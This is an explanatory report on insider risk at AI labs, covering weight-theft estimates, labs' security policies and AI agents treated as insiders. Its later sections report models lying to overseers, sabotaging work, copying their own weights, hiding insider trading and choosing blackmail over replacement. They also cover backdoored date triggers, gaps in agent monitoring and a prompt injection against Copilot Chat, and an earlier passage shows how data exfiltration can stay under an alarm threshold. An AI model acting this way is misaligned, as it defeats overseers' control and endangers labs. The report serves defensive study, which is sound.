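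| Assumption | Willing thieves with access | Attempts that succeed | Expected thefts a year | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves are no likelier than others to have access | 0.06 | 10% | 0.006 | 1 |
| Half of the thieves have access | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 | 25 times |
| Half have access, and one in five of those is an administrator | 1.5 | 24% | 0.36 | 60 times |

The figures are invented, but they bear on two practical decisions. One is whether to reduce the number of people with access. Under the first assumption, cutting the group from 60 people to 30 halves the risk. Under the second, the cut helps only if it removes thieves or makes it harder for them to gain access, and a determined thief may be among the last to give up access. A lab should therefore look at how people obtain access as well as how many have it.

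The other decision is whom to vet. The screening test described earlier caught 80 percent of malicious people and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others. If the lab gives that test to the 60 people with access and thieves are spread evenly through the staff, only about 1.6 percent of the people flagged will be malicious. If half of the thieves are among the 60, the test will flag an average of 1.2 malicious people and 2.9 loyal ones, so about 29 percent of those flagged will be malicious. Vetting people for access is therefore much more useful when thieves seek access out, unless a foreign service has trained them to pass.

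### Lessons from nuclear security

Nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, draws on past failures to warn managers not to rely on any single measure, assume that background checks will solve the problem, or forget that insiders may know how the security works.

Rodney Wilkinson's attack on the Koeberg nuclear plant in South Africa shows that some attackers seek out access. After working there, he passed the plans to the African National Congress, which was fighting the apartheid government. He then returned to work at the plant and smuggled in four bombs, which exploded in December 1982, before the reactors had started up. A calculation that treated him as a random member of staff would have badly underestimated the risk.

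In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear facility, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. He knew that the facility accepted losses of a few percent as normal, so he kept his thefts within that margin.

An AI lab has a similar weakness if its software raises an alarm only when outgoing data exceeds a certain amount. In the earlier example, the smallest useful copy of a trillion-parameter model was about 63 gigabytes. A thief could send it over a year at about 173 megabytes a day without setting off a one-gigabyte daily alarm. A hard limit on the total rate, like the 100-bit limit described earlier, is safer because knowing the limit doesn't help the thief get around it.

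Bunn and Sagan also warned that insiders may conspire. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards acted together to kill her. A two-person rule offers little protection against two colluding insiders, so a lab should not let people choose who approves their requests.

The comparison with nuclear material has limits. A plant can discover a theft by weighing its uranium, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Labs therefore depend more than nuclear plants do on detecting theft as it happens.

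### Which layer protects which secret

A lab can use the same arithmetic to decide where to spend its money. If better engineering cuts the share of attempts that succeed from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected number of weight thefts falls from 0.15 a year to 0.015. If vetting and fairer treatment halve the number of willing thieves, it falls only to 0.075.

Suppose three people a year are willing to steal a short training method, and half of them know it. Technical controls might stop only one attempt in ten, because a thief can memorize the method, so the lab can expect 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 leaks a year. Doubling the share of attempts that the controls stop would reduce this to 1.2, while halving the number of willing thieves would reduce it to about 0.68.

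Technical limits therefore do the most for weights, and measures aimed at people do the most for insights, plans and unreleased findings.

Technical controls are the stronger protection for model weights, but they still depend on trustworthy administrators. Personnel measures protect insights better, though labs also need access lists to keep the number of people who know those insights small.

### Which insiders Anthropic's standard excludes

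Anthropic's published commitments give the most detail about insiders. In May 2025, the company introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The ASL-3 security standard aims to make these models' weights "highly protected against most attackers", including criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed that promise on 14 May 2025, the month the safeguards took effect. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's influence.

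Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reprints the company's note explaining the change. For weapons, the company worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of tricking the public version into answering, than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. For automated AI research, it was mainly concerned about models sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

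The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model. But one employee could post stolen weights online, where thousands of people could download them and remove the safeguards. The company could not withdraw those copies, whereas a jailbreak is easier to fix. Few employees are able to steal the weights, so such a theft is less likely, but it would do just as much harm.

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who "have persistent access or can request time-limited access" to systems that process weights. Under that definition, anyone with such access counts as sophisticated, regardless of skill. In the example above, the standard would therefore exclude all 60 people with access, who account for the entire calculated risk.

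Anthropic has measures that could stop such a person. The same report describes limits on outgoing data, approval by a second employee, hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts and central monitoring. The exclusion means the company doesn't claim these are enough. It said that defending against sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers would take further investment.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026), recommends much stronger protection once AI can automate the work of top research teams. At that point, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use its models to make a catastrophe much easier to cause. The controls should apply to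 everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

The company says it cannot commit to these recommendations alone, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the least careful companies in the lead. This is a fair argument against pausing development alone, but a weaker one against restricting a chief executive's access, which would set the company back relatively little.

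Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work by 1 January 2027 and using AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders". Anthropic also aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It calls such goals public targets, not hard commitments. It thinks AI could automate top-level research as soon as early 2027, so the stronger protection may arrive after the models that need it.

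### Contractors and cloud providers

Anthropic runs models on other companies' computers, and outside contractors rate its models' answers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate spies must cover spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres hold the weights. A defender of the policy answered that the May 2025 revision had excluded this threat. Critics replied that most readers take "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

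The dispute matters because a company's personnel measures mostly cover only its own staff. Anthropic cannot interview an engineer at a cloud provider or read that person's disciplinary record. It has to rely on encryption, contracts and the provider's own vetting.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip.

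In that account, a software flaw gave people who were meant to have limited access much more than their jobs required, and the flaw came to light because somebody spoke up. Nothing in the account suggests that the contractors took the weights.

### What the other companies promise

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 companies' safety policies. The table gives the commitments of Anthropic's main competitors as of December 2025, but companies revise these policies often.

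| Company and framework | Security commitment | Position on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Six groups of practices for models with "High" capability, including access management, operational security and auditing; more safeguards at "Critical" | Controls access, but names no class of insider that it excludes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Levels based on RAND's scale: level 2 for weapons, hacking and manipulation; level 3 for accelerating AI research; level 4 for automating it | Reaches insiders only at level 3, if it follows RAND's definitions |
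| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Access limited to a core research team at high risk, and to a small number of experts at critical risk | Reduces the number of insiders without describing protection against them |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Standards "sufficient" to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information | Could cover an insider acting alone, but does not mention insiders |

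Google DeepMind's levels leave a gap because it recommends level 2 for a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, while RAND's scale doesn't address insiders until level 3. For level 4, Google DeepMind adds that the whole field must adopt the recommendation, a condition much like Anthropic's. Meta limits its protection against theft at critical risk to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves the company to decide how much is practicable.

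xAI makes the boldest claim, since it says its standards are already sufficient. But it also accuses Li of copying confidential files in July 2025. He had access, acted without any known state backing and allegedly got the files out. xAI could answer that it does not accuse him of taking model weights.

Microsoft shows that a company can be more explicit. Its framework promises protection from "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for high-risk models.

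California's SB 53 now requires some of this through its rules on unreleased weights. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for background checks on people who could access unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. Meta declined to sign the code, but the other four companies signed at least its safety and security chapter.

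### Whether anyone outside has checked

No outside body has published a test of how well any of these five companies would withstand a human insider. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of part of a report that Anthropic issued in August. That part concerns AI models acting against the company's wishes, so it has little bearing on the risk from a bribed employee. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

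Version 3.4 requires a full outside review when a risk report covers a model able to automate research and omits information an expert would need. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of all or part of a report, but the results may stay private. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not judge the results.

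Secrecy makes internal checks on risk reports harder. Anthropic used to require that all staff with ordinary clearance see its unredacted risk reports. In July 2026 it reduced the requirement to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the need to compartmentalise sensitive details. The change makes a leak less likely, but it also means fewer people can notice errors in a report.

In the absence of published tests, outsiders have estimated the labs' levels on RAND's scale:

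- **May 2025:** Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working on level 5 security, thought most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, called this a personal estimate and said some labs were much lower.
- **Spring 2026:** *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written shortly after Anthropic's security lapses in March and April, put the leading companies broadly at level 3. It noted that a few of Anthropic's measures came closer to level 4.
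- **Later press accounts from 2026:** The articles relaying the Financial Times's report on security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3, or simply below it.

The estimates are close together, but they are not independent, because everyone can read the same company statements. Nobody has published a score for each measure. A single level also hides differences between layers. A lab could limit outgoing data at level 4 but vet its administrators at level 2, and an insider would look for the weaker layer. Level 3 is RAND's first level meant to stop insiders, so a lab just below it should assume that a disgruntled employee with access could succeed.

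### What higher levels would need from government

A company can buy better locks and hire investigators, but it has no intelligence service to tell it which of its employees a foreign state is discussing. This limitation matters most at levels 4 and 5, where the attacker is a state. Thiergart argued that companies and government would have to build a solution for level 5 together.

Existing government security methods would not transfer easily to AI labs. Thiergart said that security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that labs could not replace their many foreign engineers, and that the compartments used in secret programmes would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a guarded site in the desert. Thiergart wanted new forms of vetting open to anyone willing to work for the American side, and proposed rewarding secure labs with cheaper electricity or exemptions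 from building rules.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, made four more specific proposals. Their main concern was secret tampering with models, which an insider could also carry out:

1. Intelligence agencies would stage attacks on AI companies' infrastructure to find weaknesses.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the government, would publish voluntary security guidance.
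3. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where companies and security agencies could share information about threats.
4. The government's advanced research agencies would fund work on detecting tampering and securing AI infrastructure.

Staged attacks would be the best test of how personnel measures and technical controls work together. Attacking only software won't show whether an employee would approve a strange request from a friend, and a staff questionnaire won't reveal an unguarded server. A realistic exercise could send in a job applicant with a false history, get that person onto a project and see which control detected the deception first. It would need strict rules, because tricking staff can damage the trust that makes them report real problems.

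One objection to a larger government role is that government help gives officials power over the company. An agency that vets researchers can effectively decide who works on advanced AI, and it may confuse dissent with disloyalty. J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing that examined his politics and his opposition to a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government overturned the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Officials can also intervene quickly, as they did in June 2026 when export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models.

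Governments also leak, as when Snowden took documents from an intelligence agency. A central file of every lab's weaknesses would be a valuable target, so companies should share descriptions of attacks and fixes but keep detailed information about their defences in-house.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for financial support from the US government, but also for AI companies to put more of their own capital into security research. It reports that OpenAI was worth $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026 and Anthropic $380 billion after one in February. Taxpayers have a good reason to fund protection against harms to the public, but less reason to pay for access controls that guard a company's profits.

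The case for government help is strongest where only government can provide it: intelligence about foreign recruiters, checks against classified records, and realistic test attacks by professionals. The companies can pay for nearly everything else. The independent appeals suggested earlier would reduce the danger of political vetting. Agencies could offer all of this without taking control of the labs or demanding copies of their models.

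## Applying personnel security to AI agents

Employers designed these measures for people, but AI agents now do much of the work at leading labs and need much of the same access. These agents are models that can run code, open files and work for hours with little supervision.

In January 2026, top engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI said AI was writing all of their code (Nolan, 2026). By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Agents also work on live systems, sometimes with access that would make an employee count as an insider. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed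 a fix in about two hours.

### The argument for treating agents as insiders

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as a person who breaks an organisation's trust by acting in ways that could do harm. Martin used to head the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer studies AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute. They say the definition works equally well for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity", because the risk comes from trusting something with access to what the organisation values.

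Known human insiders differ in how deliberately they act, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, how much access they have, and whether they became a threat before or after joining. Martin and Mercer argue that AI systems differ in the same ways. For example, a company might deploy a model that already has a harmful tendency, or a safe model might start to behave differently after developers revise its instructions or an attacker tampers with them.

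*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower case about US government policy. The memo comes from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It defines insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. Models now have this access, since the US military runs them on classified networks and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. As evidence that models could do such damage, the memo cites experiments in which they sabotaged work, lied to their overseers or tried to copy their own weights elsewhere.

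Most federal rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency could follow them exactly and never check its models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend three measures to close this gap:

1. Test each model under attack, in the kind of setting where it will work.
2. Monitor it continuously once it is in use, and block harmful actions promptly.
3. Add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

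They also want the rules to specify which behaviour ends a model's access. Apollo does this kind of testing itself, which is a reason for some caution about its priorities, but the rules do have this gap, and closing it would take little effort.

The memo goes further and calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This is true of the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it, but less true of prevention, which depends on why the leak happened.

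### Whether a model has motives

The strongest objection to the comparison is that a model's "motives" may not resemble a person's. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model managing investments acted on an inside tip, despite instructions saying the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. A person who did that would be lying to avoid trouble, but Martin and Mercer think the model may have produced likely text in response to an instruction to make money, without anything comparable to human deceit. Pistillo and colleagues concede that a model that misbehaves in a controlled test may not do so in real work.

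If the objection is right, most of what researchers know about spies does not apply to AI models, because models do not get divorced, fall into debt or miss a promotion. Martin and Mercer accept that no comparable body of knowledge exists for AI.

However, a company can limit the harm an agent does without determining what the agent intends. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to employees not authorized to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Tighter access limits would reduce that kind of damage whether the agent was malicious, confused or wrong. The objection is much more serious for measures that try to predict or change motives, such as screening and punishment.

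### Least access, compartments and logs

Limiting access is easier with agents than with people. An engineer may need 40 code repositories over a year but only two for today's task, and a company can give an agent access to those two and withdraw it when the task ends. Companies may be tempted to let the agent use all of the engineer's permissions instead. Martin and Mercer warn that agents can accumulate access over time, as employees do when they change jobs, and that an agent might persuade a manager to grant more by reporting that it cannot finish its work otherwise. Someone other than the person waiting for the result should approve such requests.

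Companies can also use compartments for AI agents. A researcher who moves from one secret project to another remembers the first, but an agent can begin each session with no record of the last one. A company can therefore use the same model in two compartments if it keeps the sessions, saved notes and files separate. This no longer works if the company trains the model on either compartment's secrets, because the model then has them in every session.

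Companies can watch agents more closely than they can watch staff. According to Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' sessions for signs that an agent departed from the user's intent or broke security rules. A second model examines the agent's actions and written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. No employer can read an employee's reasoning in this way, although Martin and Mercer caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached an answer. The review Tarre describes also takes place after the session, which is too late to stop a leak. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

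### Background checks become tests

Martin and Mercer look for a counterpart to each part of a background check. Several of their suggestions would help a company that buys a model more than the lab that built it:

| Check on a job candidate | Counterpart for a model | Value to the lab that built it |
|---|---|---|
| CV | The model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and test results | Low, because the lab wrote it |
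| Criminal record | A shared register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep | Could warn of faults that other companies have found |
| Nationality and education | Where and how the developer designed and trained it | Low, because the lab already knows |
| Associates | The data and values used in training | High if an attacker might have tampered with the data |
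| Psychological assessment | Tests for stable traits, such as a tendency to flatter users | Uncertain, because results so far are patchy |

Direct testing is more useful than any of these, since a lab can put a model through the same situation thousands of times. If a model misbehaves at random in a fraction *r* of sessions, the chance of seeing the fault at least once in *n* tests is

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

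If a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, 1,000 tests have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and 30,000 tests have about a 95 percent chance. A lab can run 30,000 automated tests. But if its agents run 100,000 sessions a day and the tests missed the fault, it would appear about ten times a day.

The formula assumes that the tests resemble the work. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company said it paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

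Some faults appear only under a particular condition. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to put security flaws into its code when the year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A lab could run many tests and still miss it if none of them used the later date.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that behaves correctly in every evaluation and misbehaves only in use. It concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This conclusion follows from the definition and doesn't show how common these agents are. The survey recommends relying more on monitoring during use, but logs may show nothing unusual until whatever triggers the misbehavior occurs.

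Human screening has a similar weakness, since most known spies began spying after they were hired. A company should therefore repeat its tests of an AI model whenever it changes the model's instructions, tools or training. An upgraded model is more like a new employee, even if it keeps the name and permissions given to its predecessor.

### Contracts and punishment

Courts can enforce a confidentiality agreement against the people and companies around a model, such as the engineer who runs the agent or an outside supplier, but not against the model itself. An engineer who tells an agent to copy secret files to a private account is as responsible as one who copies them by hand. It is much less clear who is responsible if the agent discloses a secret that nobody asked it to disclose. Martin and Mercer note that there is no consensus on who should answer for harm an AI system causes. Labs can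 settle part of this in advance by stating in their agreements that employees are responsible for the access they give agents.

Criminal penalties also work only on people, since nobody knows whether a model has anything comparable to a career or freedom to lose. Threatening to replace it might even be counterproductive. Martin and Mercer mention a test in which a model could either blackmail its user or accept replacement, and it chose blackmail. The test was contrived, but it doesn't support the idea that such threats make models safer. Martin and Mercer would instead deter outsiders by convincing them that the company would discover any attempt to plant or manipulate a model.

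Another difference is that American and European laws protect some employees who report dangers to the authorities, whereas Pistillo and colleagues list whistleblowing by a model as a possible leak. A lab could give its agents an approved way to raise concerns with a particular person inside the company. This would preserve some of the benefit of whistleblowing without letting a model decide which outsiders should see secret files.

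### One fault in every copy

The comparison between AI agents and staff is most misleading about how many could be untrustworthy at once. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being willing to steal. On average, it has one such employee, and colleagues may notice that person. Suppose the lab also runs 1,000 copies of one model, which has a 0.1 percent chance of a serious hidden fault. The average is again one faulty agent, but because the copies share any such fault, the lab has either none or 1,000.

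Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions offers much less protection when the approvers are copies of the same AI model, because both copies may share a fault. If one in 1,000 employees is willing to steal, the chance that two independent employees both are is about one in a million. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of a similar fault and its copies always share it, the chance that both copies have it is still one in 1,000. The real figure could be lower, since copies with different instructions may behave differently, but they are far less independent than two people. According to the *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), from Google DeepMind, fewer than 0.1 percent of human employees are insider threats, but the problem could affect nearly all of a company's deployed agents.

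At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes, most of which Claude also wrote. The company calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But it attributes the code containing those bugs to human engineers, so the figure does not measure how often Claude would notice a flaw that Claude itself tends to introduce.

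Martin and Mercer recommend having models from different vendors check one another, much as colleagues notice each other's odd behaviour. An AI lab that does this might have to show secret code to a competitor's service. It could avoid this by running an openly released model on its own servers, though models trained on similar data may still share some faults.

Outside manipulation spreads in the same way. A foreign recruiter has to win over each employee separately, but hidden instructions in a document that mislead one copy of a model will probably mislead others. But a lab can also suspend or correct every copy at once, which it could never do with its staff. Suspending them becomes more disruptive as agents take over more of the work, so a lab needs a way to keep operating without them.

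### An assistant that can read everything

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that an internal assistant with broad access to a company's files may reveal compartmented information to a user who is not cleared for it, even if no one has bad intentions. They report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly concerned about this.

In RAND's invented company, Dr Chen works on training data in the SUMMIT compartment and is not cleared for ALPINE, which holds the secret training recipe. Suppose the company adds an assistant whose account can read every file, and she asks it which mix of data would make the next training run most efficient:

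1. The assistant's search tool finds three relevant files: a general guide to training data, SUMMIT's notes on data quality, and ALPINE's settings for the recipe.
2. The tool adds all three to the text that the model reads.
3. The model writes an answer that includes the ALPINE settings.
4. The log records that the assistant's account opened an ALPINE file, which it also does every day for ALPINE's own members, so nobody receives an alert.

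Dr Chen has now learned part of the recipe without trying to, although the company's compartments were supposed to give her only a summary.

The company can prevent this with a permission check between the first two steps. Bhatt, Rajore and Aggarwal (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, propose that an assistant should use a document only if everyone in the conversation may see it. If *U* is the set of people in the conversation and *A(d)* is the set authorised to see document *d*, the tool passes *d* to the model only when

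*U ⊆ A(d)*

which means that every member of *U* also belongs to *A(d)*. The check gives these results:

| File | Who may see it | Dr Chen alone | Dr Chen and an ALPINE colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| General guide | All staff | Used | Used |
| SUMMIT notes | SUMMIT members | Used | Blocked, because the colleague is not cleared |
| ALPINE settings | ALPINE members | Blocked | Blocked, because Dr Chen is not cleared |

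The check has to run in ordinary software outside the model. Telling the model to keep ALPINE secret is weaker, because the settings would still be in the text it reads and a user might get them by rephrasing the question. The assistant also should not say that it has withheld an ALPINE file, since that would reveal what the compartment works on. It can direct every user to the normal procedure for requesting information.

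Checking access to documents doesn't stop a model from revealing secrets it learned in training, because there is no file to block. Bhatt and colleagues therefore apply the same rule to training data, and Microsoft has used their method in a product that lets companies train models on their own documents. Under this rule, a lab with ten compartments could have to maintain ten separately trained assistants. From ISL2 upwards, RAND asks companies to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary.

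The check also relies on accurate permissions. A copy of the ALPINE settings saved in a folder open to all staff might go unnoticed for years, but an assistant that searches every folder could find it in seconds. A company should look for such copies before it switches the assistant on.

The check also does not stop an outsider from misusing an authorised person's access. In 2025 researchers showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, send source code and passwords from users' private repositories to an attacker. The users were entitled to see their own code, so a permission check would have approved every file. Preventing this kind of theft requires limits on where the assistant can send data. At ISL4, RAND rules out coding assistants that run on another company's servers.
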